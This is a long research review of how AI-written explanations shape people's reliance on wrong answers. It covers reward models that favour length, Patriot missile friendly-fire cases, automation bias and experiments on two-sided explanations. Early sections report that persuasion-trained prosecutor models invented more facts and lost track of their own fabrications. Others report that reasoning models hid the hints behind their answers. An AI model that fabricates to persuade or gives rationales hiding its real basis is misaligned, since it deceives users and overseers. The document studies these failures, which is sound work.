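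Training on approval also rewards features unrelated to correctness. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stock phrasing in research papers, summarises earlier findings that raters and reward models favour longer answers, lists, bold text and agreement with the user's own views. Much of the measured gain from this training comes from length alone, and a model that has learned to write at length will also do so when its answer is wrong.

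Rewarding a model for being believed can lead it to invent more facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play the prosecutor in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, also a language model, to convict. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. With jurors who started at 10%, the smallest prosecutor raised that probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points after it. Invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six.

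Both invented claims and logical arguments went with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The prosecutor models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, which the researchers tested by asking them whether particular invented claims were true. The jurors were not human, and developers of ordinary assistants don't reward persuasion this directly. Still, a reward that depends on what the listener ends up believing pushes models toward fabrication unless something else in the training counteracts it.

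### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An unfaithful rationale can also look sound because it leaves out the faulty step. Its quality is then unrelated to whether the answer is right, so a and b are equal.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what led to its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in an earlier test of this kind, reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, though they were more faithful than models without reasoning training. When the hint points to a wrong answer, the reader sees a step-by-step case for that answer, usually with no mention of the hint that would give them reason to doubt it.

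The final answer that users see may be less candid than the model's reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two and found that hints appeared more often in the traces. The comparison relies on keyword counts, so it indicates the direction of the difference but not a precise rate. The study also found unfaithful reasoning in every model family it tested, and more of it when the hint applied social pressure than when it involved breaking a rule.

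Similar failures occur without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which leading models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" In the paper's own example, a model asked to pick two programmes from a list of 14 chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, the model attributed the choice to the show's fame and did not mention something else that had driven it.

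*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions, and argues that models' explanations of themselves do help. This is a reasonable test, and an explanation that passes it contains real information about the model. But human readers seem to get little of that information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

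### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) report in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that false explanations persuade better than true ones, though from the points above one would expect the two to persuade about equally well. Their 589 participants gave 11,780 ratings in total. They rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason, which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had written by completing "This is false because" or "This is true because". GPT-3 wrote the honest and deceptive explanations in the same way, and the two kinds did not differ in length, reading level or tone.

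| Effect of a wrong verdict on belief (5-point scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when a deceptive explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Both further changes were statistically significant. In both columns, the bare label accounts for about 70% of the total shift and the explanation for the rest. This is consistent with the experiments on factual questions and used cars, where most people accepted wrong answers even without reasons.

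Deceptive explanations moved belief more than honest ones (by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones), but this finding is less secure. The researchers hadn't preregistered the comparison, and they measured persuasion as the distance between a person's first and second ratings, which favours deception. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may explain the difference, but the limits of the scale alone might explain it. The analysis also treats every rating as independent, although each person gave many, so the reported p-values are probably too small.

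Personal qualities that ought to protect people mostly didn't. People who did well on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were no harder to mislead, and those who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more when a deceptive explanation supported them. Trust in AI made people more responsive to wrong labels, but it didn't significantly increase the extra effect of the explanation. That effect therefore seems to come from more than deference to a trusted machine.

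Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its reasons would not establish the conclusion even if they were true (p = .02). This is good evidence against the idea that any text that looks like a reason will persuade people. But invalid explanations also went with lower belief in true headlines, by 0.31 points (p = .13), and there lower belief means that the deception worked better. A muddled argument may make people doubt a headline whichever way it argues, which would protect them only when the headline is false.

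### Content or style

Marusich and colleagues found the highest reliance with neutral explanations in the income and student tasks, although more persuasive writing should raise acceptance if readers respond to appearance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separates style from argument more cleanly. Its 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, then heard an AI assistant argue against it and decided again. The assistant always made the same counterarguments, but its versions used a warm tone, tailored the explanation to the person, did both, or did neither. The version with neither persuaded people most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, but combining them restored the effect. People deferred to the assistant in every version, and those who rated their own knowledge of AI higher relied on it more.

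Writing style explains little, at least over the range these experiments covered. Certain properties of the content matter more. People marked down explanations that contradicted themselves and, for false headlines, explanations whose reasons didn't support the conclusion. They didn't mark down explanations that made false claims, because they usually had no way of knowing the claims were false. A reader without outside information can judge whether the reasons are consistent and seem to lead to the answer, and a language model can write reasons like that whether the answer is right or wrong.

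## How does a written argument differ from a flag on a radar track?

A flag on a radar screen is a symbol beside a track, with no written reasons that a reader could find fluent or well argued. Yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews acted on wrong flags and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. So persuasion can't be the only reason people accept wrong advice, and written arguments are a new problem only if they affect people in some way that flags don't.

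### Two shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots them down. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system picked up a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the symbol on the crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the track with the identification friend or foe system (IFF), an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

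The symbol was wrong because the classification rules were loose. The computer's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew checked by sending an IFF query, but this check was weaker than it looked. The system already treats the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the query probably gave the crew the same evidence twice. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit display didn't show.

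Better evidence existed, but the crew did not have access to it. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could talk to their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Waiting would also have helped, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

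Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. The agreement made operators at all three posts "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

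Central Command's summary doesn't explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. It does show that three posts agreed without having three separate pieces of evidence. If the radar picture and classification rules they shared misled one post, they could easily mislead the others.

### How often the flags were right

The crews had reasons to trust the system. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war, according to a US Army Research Laboratory review, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and in the other two (18%), they mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft.

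The same two mistaken shootdowns were rare relative to the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war, or about one mistaken shootdown per 20,500 flights. But Iraq fired only nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, so friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very rare error accounts for a large share of the engagements. If there had been as many missiles as friendly flights, the same error rate would have made only about one engagement in 20,000 a mistake.

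These figures count only the flags on which crews fired. If crews held fire on other wrong flags, the share of wrong flags was higher than 18%.

A crew that fired on every flag could still have been following a sensible policy. Let r be the chance that a flag is right, M the harm from leaving a real missile alone, and L the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when:

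r × M > (1 − r) × L

If r was 9/11, firing was the better choice unless shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as ignoring a missile. This comparison leaves out the third option, waiting a few seconds and looking again.

The figure also combines two kinds of flag. The "ballistic missile" flag was right in nine out of ten engagements, which accounts for all nine successes. The only target engaged as an "anti-radiation missile" was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it is consistent with the British board's complaint that the criteria for that flag were too broad. A crew who knew that one flag was much less reliable than the other would have had good reason to treat them differently.

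Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, but that this information didn't reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army's culture encouraged crews to trust the system "without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had also practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of friendly aircraft had atrophied.

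Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board points to Patriot's design, describing its operation as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly.

### Following an alarm and trusting its silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two ways of depending on them. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means assuming that no action is needed when it is silent. Accepting a wrong AI recommendation is usually called overreliance, but in these terms it is an error of compliance.

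The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made both mistakes. They complied with a symbol that was wrong. They also relied on the IFF, which is in effect a detector of friendly aircraft, and assumed that none was there because it detected none.

Responding to an alarm and relaxing when it is quiet are separate habits, and different errors should weaken them. People learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds for nothing, and they learn to keep watch even when it is quiet if it often misses things. A single question about how much someone trusts the system can't measure the two habits separately.

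*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a simulated flight experiment in which participants had an automated aid and faced 100 events. They followed 65% of the aid's wrong directives and missed 41% of the events it did not flag. Participants who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding a second person would help. She had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. In each pair, a pilot responded to events and a co-pilot helped monitor the instruments. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, participants missed 1.85 events and followed 3.25 wrong directives, and pairs did no better than people working alone.

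Someone who misses 1.85 events out of six misses about 31%. If two such people watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or roughly 0.6 events out of six. But the experiment detected no benefit from adding a second person. Part of the reason may be that the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, although real second crew members have other work too.

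In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they must verify. Only participants who had learned beforehand about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong directives, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they still followed more than two in five. Learning about the errors did not affect how many events participants missed.

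Targeting decisions are also made under time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions and changed the time limits towards the end of the task. They hypothesized that people who are short of time rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. The Patriot cases are consistent with this but don't test it, because no similar crew had more time to assess the same track.

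### Operators who saw an agent's reasons

Some displays give a few words of explanation, more than a bare flag but less than a full paragraph. Experiments on agent transparency use such displays, and one set of these experiments concerns a convoy and its route.

In the first of two experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, guided a convoy of three simulated vehicles through a city while answering messages from headquarters and looking out for armed people. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, six of which were wrong. Participants already had enough information from other sources to spot the wrong ones.

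One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second also saw the reason, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog". A third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

| Average per participant | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
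| Time to decide | 3.5 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Trust score on a survey | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

The short reason cut overreliance by about two-thirds and barely changed how often people rejected good advice. The group averages imply that d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2. By contrast, the language-model explanations in the experiments on factual questions and used cars mostly made people accept more advice.

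The most likely cause is that participants could check the reason RoboLeader gave. They had a map and a stream of messages from headquarters, some of which contradicted RoboLeader. A participant who sees "Dense Fog" knows which message to compare it with, while one who sees only "change recommended" would have to go through the map and all the messages.

People who saw the report's age as well as the reason accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the reason (p = .016), and almost as many as people who were shown no reason. They also gave the system the highest trust score, while the group that made the fewest errors gave it the lowest.

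This result suggests that a date on the report might not have helped the officer with the closed bridge catch the mistake. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how quickly fog clears. The researchers think that the extra line created ambiguity and that people responded by deferring to the agent. A date probably helps only readers who know how soon the information goes stale and have somewhere to look for a newer report.

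In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used eye movements to investigate why participants accepted wrong suggestions. They concluded that participants who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed. Both groups made this mistake, so a count of accepted errors can't distinguish complacency from overload. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) also link greater mental effort with more complacent behaviour.

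The benefit of the short reason didn't carry over to the second experiment. Participants saw information about the suggested route as well as the current one, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on whether they accepted wrong suggestions. Differences between individuals mattered more. The first result therefore seems to depend on people having little other information, though Wright and colleagues did describe it as similar to an earlier finding by Mercado and colleagues.

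Neither experiment tests a paragraph of argument, because the reasons participants saw were closer in form to a second flag. "Dense Fog" is a label from a short list, and participants took about three seconds to decide, enough time to read a few words at most.

### Flag and argument side by side

A written argument and a flag on a radar track differ in several ways that could matter to the person reading them. Experiments support some of these differences, and the rest are guesses.

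| | Flag | Written argument | Evidence that the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A few fixed labels | Any words, fitted to the case | Inferred |
| Error rate | Countable for each label | Varies with the question | Inferred |
| Checking | Against the track's own data | Against evidence someone has already selected | Partly tested |
| Second reader | Sees the same symbol | Reads the same case | Tested for simple cues, inferred for arguments |
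| Record | "It met the criteria" | Reasons ready to copy | Conjectured |
| Time | Seconds to a minute | Minutes to days | Inferred |

A fixed vocabulary makes a wrong flag look identical to a right one. The Tornado was marked with the same symbol as a real missile, so the crew could judge the label only by its past record. An argument could in principle be more informative, because a system might produce weaker arguments when it is wrong, as the invented System Y did. On the hard factual questions, however, readers rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. In that case, an argument gives readers no more information than a flag about whether the answer is right, but it also gives them reasons to believe it. This evidence comes from ordinary adults answering trivia questions, so it is an inference that operators would respond the same way.

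A flag's error rate is easier to learn than a written argument's because the same flag appears many times. An operator can count how often a track labeled "anti-radiation missile" turns out to be an aircraft. Each argument is different, and arguments may be less reliable on some subjects than on others even when the tone is the same.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time about roads and 50% of the time about the enemy's intentions, and nine out of ten questions are about roads. An officer who tracks its accuracy will find it right about 90% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%), and may trust it that much on questions about intentions too. Jones and colleagues found that people learn to distrust a bad adviser when they get feedback, but the advisers in their study were bad on every kind of question.

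The difference is smaller in practice than this suggests. The Patriot's errors also varied by case, since the Tornado fitted the criteria only once it began to descend. Crews can learn very little from 11 engagements in a war. They can learn a flag's error rate only if somebody collects the figures and passes them on, which the Army had not done.

To check a flag, an operator compares it with the measurements behind it. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a Patriot crew has 10 to 60 seconds to identify a target, using the predicted point of impact, IFF and the track's flight history. These can contradict the flag. But the check helps little when the flag is already based on the same evidence, as in the Tornado case.

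With an argument, by contrast, the officer could verify every claim in the paragraph about the northern road, find them all true, and still send the convoy to a closed bridge because the paragraph left out the closure. Checking an argument line by line can therefore make a reader more confident without making the conclusion any safer.

Experiments have tested part of this. RoboLeader's short reasons helped in the first experiment, where participants could compare them with other messages. In the proposal screening, the rationales had no detectable effect on rejections that concerned checkable facts. No experiment described here compared a flag with a paragraph on the same decision.

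A second reader should be a safeguard for both arguments and flags, but the evidence on simple cues is discouraging. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, and two batteries and a command centre reinforced each other's mistake over Karbala. More recently, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets and hit one. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They blamed miscommunication and oversights, so the shootdown is evidence about crews in general more than about flags.

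Two people who read the same written argument share a list of considerations, not just a symbol like a flag. The earlier estimate that two screeners who had read GPT-4's rationale would both reject a proposal 31% of the time assumed that they decided independently. If the rationale draws them to the same points, they will both reject the proposal more often than that, and any discussion between them will start from the same reasons. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared pairs who had read the same rationale with pairs who had read none.

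The record matters after a mistake, though even a flag gives its user some protection from blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* reported Central Command's finding that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Central Command also took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18.

 

A written argument may protect an officer from blame better than a flag does, because it addresses the particular decision and the officer can copy it into the log. An officer who rejects the recommendation has to write their own reasons, and will look worse if the rejection turns out badly. Cummings (2006), writing with military systems in mind in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that decision aids are especially vulnerable to ethical pitfalls involving accountability. Skitka's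 finding about people who handed over responsibility is consistent with this idea. But no experiment in this report measured whether a ready justification makes people accept more wrong advice, so the idea remains a conjecture.

The two cues differ most in how much time people have to judge them. A Patriot crew has about a minute to respond to a flag on a radar track, while a planning staff may have days to consider a written argument. Readers can use the extra time to check other sources or to read the argument more closely. Which they do is an open question, and probably depends on whether they have another source to check.

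### Are they the same habit?

The figures give a good deal of support to the sceptical view that all of this is one old habit of not checking. People followed 65% of wrong directives in Skitka's flight task, and they accepted 54% of RoboLeader's wrong suggestions when these came without reasons. In the used-car task, they accepted 60% of wrong verdicts that had no explanation. The tasks have little in common, so the similarity of these rates is partly luck, but in each task a bare cue misled people more than half the time. Written explanations added two to nine percentage points. In the headline experiment, too, the bare label produced about 70% of the change in belief.

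*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users who misunderstand a system and to interfaces that mislead even highly trained pilots. Both causes apply to a chatbot as easily as to a radar console.

Still, a failure to check can't explain all the effects of written arguments. Wen and colleagues' readers used their full three minutes and accepted far more wrong answers once the model had learned to argue for human approval. They spent that time working on the argument. Participants in the headline experiment believed false headlines less when the supporting reasons were logically invalid, which means they were weighing the reasons, and a flag on a radar track doesn't give any.

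A flag and a written argument probably share most of their effect, and the argument adds a smaller one of its own. Telling a radar operator to slow down and look at the track again is sound advice because the track can contradict the flag, but telling an officer to slow down and reread the rationale may only give the officer another chance to be persuaded by it.

Nobody reads a paragraph while a missile is coming, so an air-defense console is the wrong place to look for the effect of written rationales. But the minute in which the Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado followed a long series of slower decisions, made at desks by people with time to read. Someone had chosen the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and others had written return routes for aircraft without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were. The British board counted both among the contributory factors.

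The US military wants to use language models in that kind of work. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to bring language models and simulations into operational planning, starting with the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The award is evidence of what the Pentagon intended, but not of how planners respond when such a system is wrong. Still, a planner who asked such a system whether the criteria for a hostile track were too broad would get an answer in prose, with reasons, and would have time to read them all.

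## Do arguments for and against the answer help?

A one-sided rationale gives a planner only reasons to agree with the system's recommendation. If the system also gave reasons against it, the planner could at least weigh the two sides. Researchers have tried four ways of including opposing arguments.

| Format | How it might look to the convoy officer | Does the officer see a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
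| Contrast | "Take the northern road rather than the southern one, because its bridge carries heavier vehicles" | Yes |
| Two-sided explanation | "Take the northern road. For: it is shorter. Against: the bridge report is a day old" | Yes |
| Case for each option | One paragraph for the northern road and one for the southern road | No |
| Debate | Two models argue for different roads and answer each other | No |

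Some researchers use "contrastive explanation" for the first format and others use it for the third. The difference matters because readers who see no recommendation can't simply accept it, but they can't benefit from it either.

### Contrasting the answer with the one a person would choose

People who ask why a system recommended one option usually have another in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that ordinary rationales teach people little, partly because they don't address the answer the reader would have given.

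Their system tries to predict that answer. One model learned from a kinesiology expert which exercise suits a person with given goals, abilities and preferences. A second learned from crowd workers which exercise lay people tend to pick. The system finds how the two choices differ, and GPT-4 describes the differences in a short paragraph. For a character who wants to lose weight, GPT-4 might write that running is a cardio exercise, which helps with weight loss, and that Pilates isn't.

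In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for a series of invented characters. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with AI help, then five more alone. One group worked without AI throughout. On the last five tasks, after adjustment for scores on the first five, people who had read explanations contrasting the AI's answer with the predicted human choice got 47% right. People who had read ordinary rationales got 39% (p = .02), and people who had worked without AI got 32%. The contrasts didn't lower accuracy while people had the AI's help. People who had read contrasts with a random exercise instead got 41% on the last five, which was only marginally significantly different from 47%.

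So the contrasts taught people something, which few explanations have done. They are less promising for exposing a wrong recommendation. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14 tasks. On the other four, it recommended the wrong exercise that lay people were most likely to choose and compared it with the next most likely wrong choice, so the comparison left out the right answer. Similarly, a system could explain to an officer why the northern road was better than the southern one on a day when the convoy should have stayed put.

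### A case for each option and no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that contrastive explanation is still a way of persuading people to accept the machine's answer. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against that and any alternative you raise, but never tells you what to decide. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster.

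Miller calls the Prudence approach *evaluative AI*. The system supplies evidence for and against each option the person wants to consider. It may help narrow the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. Miller draws on research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experienced decision-makers use intuition to reach a short list and then look for evidence about each item on it. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing attention on one option. Miller intends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely, leave time to explore, and have a person accountable for the result, which fits a planning staff much better than a Patriot crew.

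If an AI gives arguments for and against the options without recommending one, people have no recommendation to over-rely on. They can still choose the wrong option because the argument for it was better written, so the format should be judged by whether people choose correctly. Miller's paper presents an argument but reports no experiment of its own.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested something close to it. They had 80 crowd workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check, such as a claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. There were five groups of 16:

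- One group saw only the claim.
- One read ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia.
- One read a ChatGPT explanation, written from the same paragraphs, that gave a verdict and reasons. The verdict was right on 78% of the claims.
- One read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no overall verdict.
- One read the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation together.

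| What readers saw | Readers' accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Readers' accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Readers of the one-sided explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Seeing both sides raised accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56% (p = .009), but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right (p = .008). Readers of both sides didn't do significantly better than readers of the Wikipedia paragraphs on either set of claims. The paragraphs took longer, about 2.5 minutes per claim compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation.

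The two-sided group's overall accuracy is about 69% when the two columns are weighted by how often ChatGPT was right. Si and colleagues report 73% for the paragraphs and 74% for the one-sided explanation. Someone who accepted every ChatGPT verdict would have scored 78%.

If any judgment that matches ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, even from readers who never saw the verdict, d′ is about 0.74 with the one-sided explanation and 0.76 with both sides, while c moves from −0.76 to −0.23. Seeing both sides made people much less inclined to side with ChatGPT, but no better at telling when it was right. Readers who saw the source paragraphs had a higher d′, about 0.91. With 16 people per group, these values are rough, but they don't suggest that a pair of arguments informed readers better than the sources behind them.

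Readers' own accounts explain part of this. In about 42% of cases, they chose the side that sounded stronger. In another 27%, both sides supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. For example, it argued against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that the planet's 14 known moons contradict it. Readers could use such mistakes as clues, but the explanations came from a 2023 model, and a model that argues competently for a falsehood would make fewer of them.

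Another claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He was also third in one explanation, but fifth in the other. Readers couldn't tell from the two texts alone which was right, and some believed the wrong one, but the disagreement showed exactly which fact to look up.

### When people have to ask for the evidence

Miller's proposal also lets the person decide which evidence to see. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested that part with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. The help came from a simple statistical model that was right in 15 of 20 cases. One group could click to see the model's evidence for and against a high income, but never saw its estimate. Other groups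 got the estimate alone, the evidence alone, both, or nothing.

Kornowicz scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The group that could click for evidence scored 0.230, worse than people with no help (0.200) and people who saw only the model's estimate (0.173). The differences among the five groups weren't significant (p = .154), and each person made only four estimates, so the ranking may be chance, but there is little sign that the evidence helped. People who could click for it also took about 52 seconds per case, versus 41 for those who saw only the estimate.

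Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the arguments on both sides every time, although a good estimate earned a fairly large bonus. When participants later described how they had decided, those who had worked alone mentioned about three of the 20 facts, and those in the evaluative group mentioned about 1.6. Some people in the evaluative group seem to have relied on the system to weigh some of the evidence, even though it gave no recommendation.

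Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which people sorted houses into low, medium and high prices. People made better decisions, and took no longer, when they saw evidence for several options and the recommendation was hidden. That display showed some evidence from the start, so nobody had to ask for it. It also used six facts per house instead of 20. Either difference could explain the better result.

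### Arguments for and against a recommended answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) make the boldest claim for two-sided text in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They kept the recommendation and added arguments for and against it. They also tested reasoning traces, which few experiments with human readers have included.

Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, answer mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school. The researchers wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, since someone who knows the answer doesn't need the explanation. Each participant judged whether eight answers, four right and four wrong, were correct, earning 25 cents for every correct judgment. Four of the problems were the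 same for everybody.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. The first saw the answer alone. The second also saw a one-sided rationale from another DeepSeek model, which was told to explain why the answer was correct. The third saw a two-sided explanation from that model, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. The fourth saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the fifth saw a short summary of the trace, similar to what most commercial chatbots display.

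| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided explanation was the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the only one with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. Their figures contradict both claims. People also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with the summary of the trace than with the answer alone. The d′ values, calculated from the first two columns, are higher for every format than for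 the answer alone, and highest for the reasoning trace.

The threshold for accepting an answer, c, was about −0.19 both with the answer alone and with the two-sided explanation, while the trace lowered it to −0.39. People who read the trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well, but they accepted more of both.

The central result for overreliance is that people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, compared with 54.2% when they saw the answer alone. Each percentage is based on 96 judgments of wrong answers. If every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 21 points fewer accepted errors to 7 points more. Palod and colleagues' own test found no significant difference (p = .156).

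The number of judgments an experiment needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

With rates near 50% and a difference of 7 points, this is 7.85 × 0.497 / 0.0049, or about 800 judgments of wrong answers per group. At four per person, each group would need 200 people instead of 25. Four judgments by one person also give less information than four by different people, because some people accept nearly everything. If the correlation between one person's judgments were 0.1, a modest figure assumed for illustration, each group would need 30% more people, or about 260.

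Two comparisons in the appendix do reach significance. People made more correct judgments with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = .032), and accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided rationale (p = .017). Both results are weaker evidence than these p-values suggest. For the first, a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems gives an odds ratio of 0.72 for the answer-alone group (range 0.53 to 0.97). Treating all 192 judgments in each group as independent gives a wider range, about 0.50 to 1.11. Accounting for repeated judgments by the same people should widen it further, so the regression probably understates the uncertainty.

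In Palod and colleagues' simpler comparison, the gain in accuracy was 7.3 points, with a range from −2.6 to 17.0. Their effect-size range for the comparison with the one-sided rationale also includes zero. These are two of 15 tests against the two-sided group, and the appendix doesn't mention a correction for multiple tests.

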